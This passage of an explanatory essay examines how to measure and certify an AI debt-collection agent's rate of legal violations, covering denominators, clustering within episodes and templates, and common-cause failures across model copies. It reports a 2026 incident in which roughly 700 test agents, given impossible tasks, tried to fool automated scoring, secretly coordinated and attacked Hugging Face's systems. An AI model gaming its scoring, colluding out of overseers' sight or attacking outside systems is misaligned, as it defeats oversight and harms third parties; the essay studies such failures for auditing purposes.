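Since debtors bear most of the harm, an auditor may also want a rate per debtor. Suppose each agency handles 100 debtors a month, so that the agent deals with 100,000 people. Its rate per person is then 20 per 100,000, or 1 in 5,000. The shares of users and debtors affected depend on where the violations fall. Counting every unlawful letter as a violation, the possibilities include:

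| Who is involved in the 20 violations | Agencies affected | Debtors affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 agencies, 20 debtors | 2% | 0.02% |
| One agency, 20 debtors | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| One agency, one debtor | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20 agencies, one debtor who owes money to all of them | 2% | 0.001% |

In the second row, one in five of the agency's own debtors is a victim. The last row is an extreme case, but people who owe money to several agencies are more exposed than anyone else, and each agency sees only its own share of the violations. To count each person only once, an auditor has to match debtors' names across agencies, which may raise privacy problems.

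US crime statistics already handle this kind of counting. The Justice Department runs a national survey that asks people about crimes committed against them, including threats and attempts. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, use the answers to estimate violent crime against people aged 12 or older in three ways:

| Measure | How it counts | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victimizations | Each person, each time | 6.67 million, or 23.3 per 1,000 people |
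| Victims | Each person once | 4.15 million, or 1.45% of people |
| Incidents | Each criminal act once | 6.08 million |

Crime statistics count two people robbed together as two victimizations and one incident. By the same method, an agent that runs one command emailing a false threat to 500 debtors causes one incident with 500 victimizations. At a rate of 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, 1.45% of people were victims, because the average victim suffered 1.6 crimes. If the crimes had fallen on people at random, the share would have been about 2.3%.

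Which of two groups has the higher rate can depend on whether the rate counts victimizations or victims. In 2023, women had a higher rate of violent victimization than men (24.2 per 1,000 against 20.8), but a slightly smaller share of women were victims (1.33% against 1.38%). Tapp and Coen don't test whether these differences are statistically significant.

The trend can depend on the measure too. Among people who identified as American Indian, Alaska Native or more than one race, the victimization rate rose from 50.4 per 1,000 in 2023 to 90.2 in 2024, while the share who were victims rose only from 3.10% to 3.22%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the group is small, so a few people with many victimizations may explain the jump. An auditor who saw the collection agent's rate per debtor nearly double would want to know whether more debtors were affected or the same ones more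 often.

When someone has suffered the same crime repeatedly and can't recall each event separately, the survey's statisticians use the victim's own estimate of the number, up to 10. This keeps repetition in the total but stops a few extreme answers from distorting it. A certifier could use the same cap instead of counting only one violation per provision, person and month. If an agent sent one debtor 30 false threats, they would count as 10, and so would 1,000 threats from an agent stuck in a loop.

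An auditor who relies on complaints will undercount violations. According to Tapp and Coen, victims or others reported about 48% of violent victimizations to the police in 2024, ranging from 24% of rapes and sexual assaults to 73% of robberies. Debtors may complain even less often, because many won't know that a threat was false or that there is a limit on calls.

Victims' answers also depend on how the questions are asked. The Justice Department gave half of its 2024 sample a redesigned questionnaire. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report a 2024 rate of 28.7 per 1,000 from the new questionnaire and 23.3 from the old one. The preliminary rate for 2025 is 25.7, which looks like an increase from 23.3 but is lower than 28.7. The agency warns against comparing the two series. Similarly, an auditor who starts interviewing debtors more thoroughly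 could raise an agent's measured rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

A count of victims also depends on how many people each violation happens to affect, as well as on the agent's conduct. Barnett (2019), who studies aviation safety, objects to measuring it by passengers killed for this reason. A Boeing 737 that hits a mountain kills 150 passengers if it is full and 50 if it is a third full, but the implications for safety are the same. Similarly, a false threat sent to an agency's whole mailing list harms ten times as many debtors if the list is ten times as long. The number of victims is the better measure of harm, and the number of incidents is better for measuring how often the agent goes wrong. A few violations, such as an unfiled cash report, have no individual victim and would not appear in a rate per person affected.

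### Injuries and accidents per hour

Workplace safety statistics divide by time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) puts the rate for US private industry in 2025 at 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers. The formula is

cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked,

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

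Dividing by hours adjusts for how long people are exposed to danger. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and two injuries a year, but one firm's workers are full-time and the other's are half-time. Both have 2 injuries per 100 workers, but the second firm's hourly rate is twice as high because its employees work half as many hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* tells employers to leave out vacation, sick leave and other time off, even if it is paid, because workers aren't exposed to workplace hazards during that time.

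Time is a worse denominator when danger is concentrated in a few moments. Barnett points out that dividing by flying hours overlooks that most airplane accidents happen at takeoff or landing. Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase* also shows that a significant proportion of accidents in the past two decades happened during takeoff, approach and landing. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, divides by flights instead and reports 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. But aviation still uses hours in its design target for catastrophic failures.

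The two units can rank airlines differently. Suppose every flight has a 1 in a million chance of an accident during takeoff or landing, plus 0.02 in a million for each hour in the air:

| | Short-haul airline | Long-haul airline |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each flight | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Accidents per million hours | 1.02 | 0.12 |

The long-haul airline is slightly more dangerous per flight but more than eight times safer per hour. A passenger deciding whether to board needs the per-flight rate.

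Comparisons between activities also depend on the denominator. AviationPros' *How safe is air travel really* describes a study by Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, that measured risk per mile, per trip and per hour, as well as over a year and a lifetime. In that study, a day of skiing was 73 times as risky as boarding a commercial aircraft. If the ski day lasts six hours and the flight two, skiing is about 24 times as risky per hour.

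The collection agent's risk is concentrated in its messages and calls to debtors, as an airplane's is in takeoff and landing. An agency that also has the agent reconcile accounts all night would have a low violation rate per hour, as a long-haul airline does, because the extra hours add little risk.

### What an hour means for an agent

An hour works as a unit for factory workers partly because people in similar jobs work at roughly similar speeds, and each person does one job at a time. Agents doing similar work can run at very different speeds, and one agent can do several jobs at once.

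If each of the collection agent's 20,000 monthly episodes takes half an hour, the agent works 10,000 hours a month, and its 20 violations come to 400 per 200,000 hours. Human collectors who took ten minutes per task would need about 33,300 hours for the same work. If they also committed 20 violations, their rate would be 120 per 200,000 hours. The agent's hourly rate would be more than three times as high, although debtors would receive the same number of unlawful letters. If faster computers then cut each episode to 15 minutes, the agent's rate would double to 800.

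A limit per hour therefore penalizes speed and rewards idling. A certifier could follow the labor statisticians and exclude time the agent spends waiting, for example for a slow database, but the remaining hours would still depend on the hardware. The certifier could instead count the hours a human would have needed, but that requires an estimate for every kind of task, and comparing violations per task is simpler.

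If an agency runs ten copies of the agent in parallel for an hour, the auditor could count one hour or ten. Counting ten is better for a certificate, because otherwise the hourly violation rate would rise with the number of copies even if each copy behaved the same.

The rate per hour helps decide how closely to supervise the agent. Suppose an agency's faulty instructions cause one violation per 100 actions. Ten copies of the agent, each taking 200 actions an hour, commit 20 violations an hour, so a manager who checks at the end of an eight-hour day finds 160. A human collector who followed the same instructions at 60 actions an hour would commit about five in the same day. The rate per action is the same, but with the agent, the agency has much less time to notice the mistake before violations accumulate.

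Time is a more natural unit when a person sets the pace. An agent that speaks to debtors by phone can't talk much faster than they can listen, so its violations per hour of conversation can be compared with a human collector's, provided the auditor adds up the hours of simultaneous calls. Time also suits harm that continues until someone stops it. If the agent wrongly reports a paid debt to a credit bureau, a lender may refuse the debtor a loan on any day until someone corrects the record. An auditor could count the days each debtor spends with a false record, much as drug researchers count patient-years.

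## How many independent observations an audit contains

By the rule of three, an auditor who reads 300,000 of the collection agent's actions and finds no violation can certify a rate of at most 1 per 100,000 actions. That calculation treats the actions as independent observations, which they seldom are. Suppose the auditor read 3,000 episodes of 100 actions each. The actions in one episode share the agency's instructions, a goal and any early mistakes by the agent, so the auditor can infer a good deal about the last 50 from the first 50.

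Research shows that an agent's actions can affect its later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent that eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after an edit had failed. Hard tasks may explain part of the difference, but actions that fail for a shared reason aren't independent either. According to *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a correct decision on one item also makes an agent more likely to break policy on a similar item in the same session. The collection agent might correctly send one debtor a final demand, then send the same letter to someone whose disputed debt the agency has to verify first.

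In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents moved files, some of which were locked, and the locks changed during the episode. In the main tests, no agent broke the rule about locked files before the first announced change. After that, agents that acted without reasoning step by step broke it more and more often.

### The design effect

Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people in one neighborhood, who tend to resemble one another. Their usual correction starts from the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

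ρ = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups).

Here the groups are episodes. If ρ is 0, the actions in an episode are no more alike than actions from different episodes. If ρ is 1, the actions in each episode are either all lawful or all unlawful. In between, when violations are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that if one action in an episode is unlawful, a second action from that episode is too.

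The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of m observations each, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an approximation that goes back to Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For 3,000 clean episodes of 100 actions:

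| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Highest rate the audit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 151,000 | 2 per 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 50,000 | 6 per 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 14,000 | 21 per 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 |

Longer episodes reduce the effective sample further. If the same 300,000 actions came from 30 episodes of 10,000, a ρ of 0.05 would leave an effective sample of about 600, and the auditor could certify a violation rate no lower than 1 per 200.

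The auditor can reduce the loss by reading fewer actions from more episodes. Reading 15 actions from each of the month's 20,000 episodes also takes 300,000 readings, but at the same ρ the design effect is only 1.7. But isolated actions don't show patterns, such as the eighth call to a debtor in a week.

### What a clean audit can't measure

The design effect is only an approximation when violations are very rare, because it corrects a variance, whereas the result of a clean audit depends on the probability of seeing no violations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls putting the effective sample size into the usual formula a "first-order heuristic" and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In that model, each episode has its own violation probability, drawn from a distribution that fits the overall rate and ρ. With ρ at 0.05, the 3,000 clean episodes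 support an upper bound of about 2.8 violations per 100,000 actions, less than half the bound of 6 from the design effect.

The gap has a simple explanation. Call an episode bad if it contains at least one violation. Then

violations per action = share of bad episodes × average violations in a bad episode ÷ actions per episode.

The 3,000 clean episodes put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the share of bad episodes, however many violations each bad episode contains. With 100 actions per episode, the limit on violations per 100,000 actions therefore equals the average number of violations in a bad episode. The design effect uses a different average, which gives more weight to the worst episodes. Suppose 19 of every 20 bad episodes contain one violation, and in the twentieth the agent gets stuck in a loop and commits 100. The plain average is about 6, but the design effect is about 84. For rare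 violations, the design effect therefore gives a cautious limit, provided the auditor has the right ρ.

An auditor can't estimate that ρ from a clean audit, because there are no violations whose clustering could be measured. Under Kaur's reporting template, the auditor should report either a ρ estimated from the test itself or an upper bound. The auditor could borrow an estimate from an older version of the agent, but the new version may fail in different ways. The only upper bound that requires no evidence is 1, which amounts to counting episodes instead of actions. If episodes are equally long, the share of unlawful actions can't exceed the share of episodes with a violation, so the limit of 1 per 1,000 holds however the violations cluster within an episode.

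It is therefore safest to treat the largest group of observations that may share a cause as the unit. Kaur applies the same reasoning to an expert who attacks a model with a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last response. That expert has run one trial, and a second would require starting again with a different operator or a new random seed.

Certifying a rate of at most 1 violation per 100,000 actions, without any assumption about clustering within episodes, takes 300,000 episodes without a violation, or 15 months of the collection agent's work.

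### Episodes built from the same template

Episodes can depend on one another too. Before deployment there are no real cases, so testers often write a limited number of scenarios and use software to vary the names, dates and amounts. Suppose the auditor's 3,000 episodes came from 50 such templates, with 60 versions of each. One template might involve a debtor who has died, and another an agency that asks for a threatening tone.

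If the agent's violations depend on the template, the 60 versions of each template will mostly turn out the same way, and the audit contains about 50 observations. By the rule of three, it shows only that the agent goes wrong in at most about 6% of templates. An agent that committed one violation in every episode of 6% of templates would have a rate of 60 per 100,000 actions, and would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing the audit if the templates were a random sample of the situations it meets. If the testers wrote down the situations they could think of, even the 6% figure is doubtful.

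Some evidence suggests that agents' rule-breaking depends on the scenario. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients in simulated worlds. Typical failures included scheduling care without the patient's permission. Such a failure occurred in 256 pairings of a model with a world, and in 68% of those pairings the model failed in at least two runs. In seven of the hard worlds, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs met all the rules. Each of those worlds contains one permission that almost all agents miss. An auditor whose templates left out those permissions could run thousands of episodes without finding the problem.

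The choice of unit can decide whether an evaluator with no observed false alarms passes. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a check of an automated evaluator that found no false alarms in 20 independent components. At 95% confidence, that supports a false alarm rate of at most 13.9%. Counting components separately under each operating condition gives 54 results with no false alarms and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The researchers based their verdict on the 20 components. Their tolerance was 20%, so the evaluator would have passed on either count. With a tolerance of 10%, it would have passed only on the count of 54.

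### Error bars in published AI evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the standard reference on clustering in AI tests. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, points out that many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one math problem in many languages. The usual standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average score, ignores these groups, while a clustered standard error accounts for whether the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together.

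Miller computed both for Anthropic models on three tests. The design effect is the square of the ratio between them:

| Test | Related questions | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Share a passage | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | Translations of one problem | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | Share a passage | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP's effective sample size is about a ninth of its number of questions, while RACE-H's is only slightly smaller than its question count, although both tests ask questions about passages. So an auditor can't tell from a test's format how much smaller its effective sample size will be.

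Researchers have mostly reported scores without any error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations. Some newer studies of agents do account for clustering. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), each customer-service task produced 24 episodes. The researchers estimated uncertainty by randomly drawing sets of whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping all of each task's sampled episodes together, and measuring how much the result varied.

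Neither technique works on an audit that finds no violations. Every random draw of its episodes also contains none, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. An auditor who trusted that figure would conclude that the agent never breaks the law.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ for agents directly in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web search and other tools, and recorded whether each answer was right. With the runs on each question treated as one group, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On a second test, which involves finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.712.

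GPT-5 had the highest ρ, on GAIA's 53 easiest questions. By the design effect formula, its 3,392 runs on those questions are equivalent to about 68 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high ρ good because the agent behaves predictably, but it also means that repeated runs give an auditor almost no new information.

If differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of one task, 400 runs spread evenly over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread evenly over 10 tasks. The auditor with 50 templates should therefore write more templates before running more versions of the existing ones.

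Developers' reports often leave out what an outsider would need to correct for clustering. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of those were harmful. The rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five were harmful.

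### How often repeated runs agree

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They ran 15 models five times on each of the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two do. The average score ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

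An earlier formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed. Figures that use it are easier to interpret because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share ranged from 31% to 77% across 13 agents in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from 52% to 72% across 12 agents in the university's *Consistency on GAIA*.

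An agent's repeated runs on the same task can be far from independent, even if they all have the same outcome on only about half of the tasks. One agent made five attempts at each airline task and completed 50% of its attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, all five would have had the same outcome on about 6% of tasks, but they did on 54%. Some tasks suit the agent and others don't, so a second run on the same task is partly a repeat of the first.

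*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a computer-use agent that solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten. No single per-run success rate fits both figures, because the first would require a rate of about 14% and the second about 90%.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed, but an agent might succeed consistently while breaking rules at random. They also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to zero where they could, so runs in ordinary use would probably agree less. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get cleaner data. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, doing so removes the variation between repeats but triples the variation between questions. An auditor who did this would have fewer useful observations, and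 the model would behave differently from the deployed one.

### Whether clustering is too small to matter

Clustering may not matter if violations are very rare. If an agent breaks the law once in 100,000 actions, two violations will hardly ever fall in the same episode. Mustahsan and colleagues measured wrong answers, which are common, so their results don't refute this. According to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide for medical researchers, ρ for a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is, so a value for wrong answers may not apply to violations.

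Correlations for rare events are also tiny in some medical studies. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites five trials of community health programs in which ρ for maternal death was between 0 and 0.00051. At 0.00051, the design effect for an episode of 100 actions would be 1.05, which an auditor could ignore.

The objection is fairly strong for short episodes. A ρ of 0.05 would mean that each violation had, on average, about five others in the same episode. Some agents do cluster their violations this way, like the one in Transluce's rubric that invented sixteen answers in a single session, but an agent that commits only isolated violations would not.

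The objection is much weaker for large groups, because the design effect multiplies ρ by the size of the group. Average community size in the maternal health trials ranged from 3,934 to 27,953 people, so even a ρ of 0.00051 would give design effects from 3 to 15. Each of the 50 templates covers 6,000 actions, so the same ρ gives a design effect of about 4. At an overall rate of 1 unlawful action per 100,000, this ρ also means that if one action in a group is unlawful, any other action in that group is about 50 times as likely as usual to be unlawful. The trial estimates of ρ are unlikely to be reliable, according to the Brazilian study, because the outcomes are so rare.

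Data on which episodes contain violations could show how much a particular agent's violations cluster. The collection agent had 20 violations in a month of 20,000 episodes. If they were independent, two would fall in the same episode in only about one month in 100, so a single such episode would be evidence of clustering. It would be weak evidence that the clustering is large enough to matter, since one pair among 20 violations implies a design effect of only about 1.1. Five violations in each of four episodes would imply a design effect of 5.

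The same count works for templates. If 20 violations fell at random on 50 equally common templates, they would affect about 17 of them. If they came from only three, the auditor should count templates as the independent observations. This check requires observed violations, so the data would have to come from an older version's logs or from tests that deliberately provoke violations.

Developers could also publish results by task. The Princeton researchers, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, which shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Little of this is public so far. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator,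 and no harm rate with the information about clustering needed to interpret it.

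## Many copies of one model failing together

Violations can cluster in time as well as in episodes and templates. Every copy of the collection agent runs the same model, so a common trigger, such as a faulty update, can make copies at hundreds of agencies break the law in the same week. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. A common trigger can leave the average violation rate unchanged and still change most of what a buyer or regulator would want to know.

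### Two deployments with the same average

Suppose AI agents are deployed in two groups of 1,000 agencies, and each group's agents take 2,000,000 actions a month. In the first group, the steady deployment, violations are independent and average 20 a month. In the second, the volatile deployment, 999 months out of 1,000 have no violations, but in the remaining month a common trigger makes 1% of actions unlawful. That month has 20,000 violations, so the average is also 20 a month.

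| | Steady deployment | Volatile deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations per month | 20 | 20 |
| Average rate | 1 per 100,000 actions | 1 per 100,000 actions |
| Usual month | 12 to 29 violations | 0 violations |
| Worst month in 1,000 | About 36 violations | 20,000 violations |
| Chance that 300,000 actions from one month are all lawful | 5% | 99.9% |

In the steady deployment, the probability of exactly k violations in a month is

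e^(−20) × 20^k ÷ k!.

The probability of 40 or more violations in a month is then about 1 in 19,000, so the agencies would see such a month about once in 1,600 years. If it happened in the first year, the developer should look for a common trigger before attributing it to chance.

An auditor who reads 300,000 actions from a random month will find no violations in the volatile deployment 999 times in 1,000. The audit therefore can't guarantee that an agent above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the trigger made every action unlawful instead of 1%, the average would be 1 violation per 1,000 actions, or 100 times the certified threshold, and the agent would still pass 99.9% of audits. Reading more actions from the same month wouldn't help, because a trigger shared by all copies affects the whole month, so each month counts as only one independent observation. By the rule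 of three, it takes about 3,000 clean months, or 250 years, to show with 95% confidence that triggers occur in at most 1 month in 1,000. A full year of clean months shows only that they occur in at most about 22% of months, at the same confidence.

Most customers of the volatile deployment would be happy with it, because the chance of no violations at any agency over ten years is about 89%. But in the bad month the average agency commits 20 violations, and if each one affects a different person, a fifth of the 100,000 debtors are affected. An insurer that had priced the risk at 20 violations a month would owe 1,000 months of expected claims at once.

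### Five kinds of common trigger

A trigger can make many copies fail together through anything they share. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists training data, model weights, the vendor's training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model.

The simplest trigger is a model update. Suppose the developer trains version 4 of the collection agent to be more persuasive, and as a side effect it starts to mention lawsuits in ordinary reminders. The vendor replaces version 3 overnight, and the unlawful threats begin at all 1,000 agencies the next morning. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. An update that caused unlawful behavior would have spread in the same way.

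The law can also change while the agent stays the same. Regulation F's limit of seven calls in seven days took effect on November 30, 2021. Before that, federal law banned harassing calls without setting a number. Suppose the collection agent had been working then and nobody had told it about the new rule. If it was calling 2% of its 100,000 debtors more than seven times a week, it would have committed about 2,000 presumed violations in the first week. A monitor that looks for changes in the agent's behavior would not have detected them.

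A widely reused prompt can trigger the same failure in only the copies that use it. A trade association might circulate instructions for the agent, which 400 agencies paste in unchanged. One line tells the agent to warn that "legal action will follow in ten days", but most of the agencies never sue anyone. Each agency thinks of the instructions as its own, which could lead an auditor to count 400 separate configurations and overestimate how much evidence there is.

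Many copies can also read the same malicious or misleading text. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded one asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With mixed commentary about the asset, every order the models placed moved the price toward its true value. When every model received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% to 68% of orders went in the right direction, depending on the model. When models made up the whole market, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. Trading badly isn't unlawful, but a website with false information about debt-collection law could similarly mislead every copy of the collection agent that consulted it.

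In these four cases, each copy would fail even if it were the only one. In the fifth, the copies influence one another.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to its records. Earlier accounts had blamed one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

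The incident began with a shared trigger, when OpenAI unintentionally gave some of the agents impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to fool the automated scoring, and their joint search for clues about how it worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often recognized that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

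The share of agents that took part depends heavily on the denominator:

| Denominator | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents OpenAI launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board once the attack picked up | 533 | Over 90% |

The last figure is close to a per-opportunity rate, since it describes what an agent did once it met others that were already attacking. The first figure depends on how many agents happened to get impossible tasks and find the board. An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would have learned little about either, because Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that an agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

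It is still unclear whether anyone broke the law. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a July note from the law firm Clyde & Co, considered it too early to say. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, thinks the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would ordinarily prohibit a human from doing this, but points out that no individual operator directed it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's own liability as an open question. A certifier can count violations before these questions are settled if it defines a violation as anything that would be unlawful for a human. By that definition, the attack included at least one violation on Mishcon de Reya's view.

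The number of violations in the intrusion is harder to determine. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events connected with it. An auditor could count each event, each of the 700 agents that took part, or a single joint attack on one company. The counting rule proposed earlier gives one violation for each legal provision broken, because there was one victim, and records it once against each model involved, however many copies joined. The rule doesn't count each agent because a certificate covers a version of a model, and the 700 agents ran on only a few models, whereas a prosecutor could charge each of 700 people who broke into an office together.

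An auditor estimating how often such attacks happen should count the attack by 700 agents as one violation, because the agents did not decide independently. But that count leaves out the scale of the attack, and the certificate would look the same if a single agent had carried it out. The auditor should report the number of copies involved next to the number of violations.

Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI confirmed which one it was. When victims can't identify the model, the violation count in a certificate depends on what the developer discloses.

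### The beta factor

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A power plant might install two backup pumps so that it still has one if the other fails. If each pump fails to start 1 time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in a million. But the pumps may share a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the work on such common-cause failures, and its first guideline on modeling them dates from 1975.

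ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines the beta factor, β, as the share of a component's failure rate that is due to common causes. If β is 10%, the two pumps fail together about 1 time in 10,000, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the simplest version of the model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*.

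That assumption is too strong for AI agents, since a trigger may reach only some copies and make only some of their actions unlawful. But β is still a useful way to describe what lies between the steady and the volatile deployment. Suppose a trigger month comes once in 1,000 months, and the average stays at 20 violations a month:

| Share of violations from common triggers (β) | Ordinary month | Trigger month | Chance that an audit of 300,000 actions finds nothing |
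|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | No trigger | 5% |
| 10% | 18 | 2,018 | 7% |
| 50% | 10 | 10,010 | 22% |
| 100% | 0 | 20,000 | 99.9% |

Even when β is 10%, the trigger month has about 100 times the average number of violations, and the audit looks almost the same as it would without triggers.

A clean audit is no more useful for estimating β than for estimating the clustering measure ρ. Engineers usually estimate β from records of past failures. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in nuclear plants, partly because such records are scarce for software. They are surely scarcer for AI agents that break the law. Even without data, a certifier can use this literature's definition of a common-cause failure, which requires both a shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components. For the collection agent, the certifier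 could list the mechanisms (the update channel, the shared prompts, the websites that all copies read) and find out how many agencies each one reaches.

### Independently written programs

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures in software by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

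In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students' background doesn't explain this, since all the shared faults the researchers had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem, such as deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, were evidently hard for everyone.

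In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, against an expected 115. Many of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same.

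When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs decide by majority, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared.

### How similar language models' errors are

Copies of one model have far more in common than two students do. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave small open models questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They measured the correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means one agent's errors don't help predict the other's and 1 means both go wrong on the same questions. Across four model families, the average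 correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

Ten forecasting agents on the same model, with an error correlation of 0.68, count as about 1.4 independent forecasters under the same effective sample size formula that applies to audits. Ten agents on different models, with a correlation of 0.40, count as about 2.2. Adding copies of one model barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.68 even a million would count as fewer than 1.5. Begin and colleagues had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. The market was right about 68% of the time with 5 copies and 70% with 40, while a single copy was right 70% of the time.

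Part of the similarity seems to come from a common stage of training in which the developer adjusts the model toward answers people prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Evidence is mixed on whether buying models from different companies solves this problem. In Begin and colleagues' tests, it lowered the correlation more than anything else they tried. But Ross and colleagues found that a shared vendor didn't predict how similarly two models traded. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, subtracted the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and value, and correlated what was left. This remainder was more alike when both models were more capable, and capable models from different companies were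 more alike than weak ones from the same company. The finding is less certain than its reported significance suggests, since the 21 pairs came from only seven models and weren't independent.

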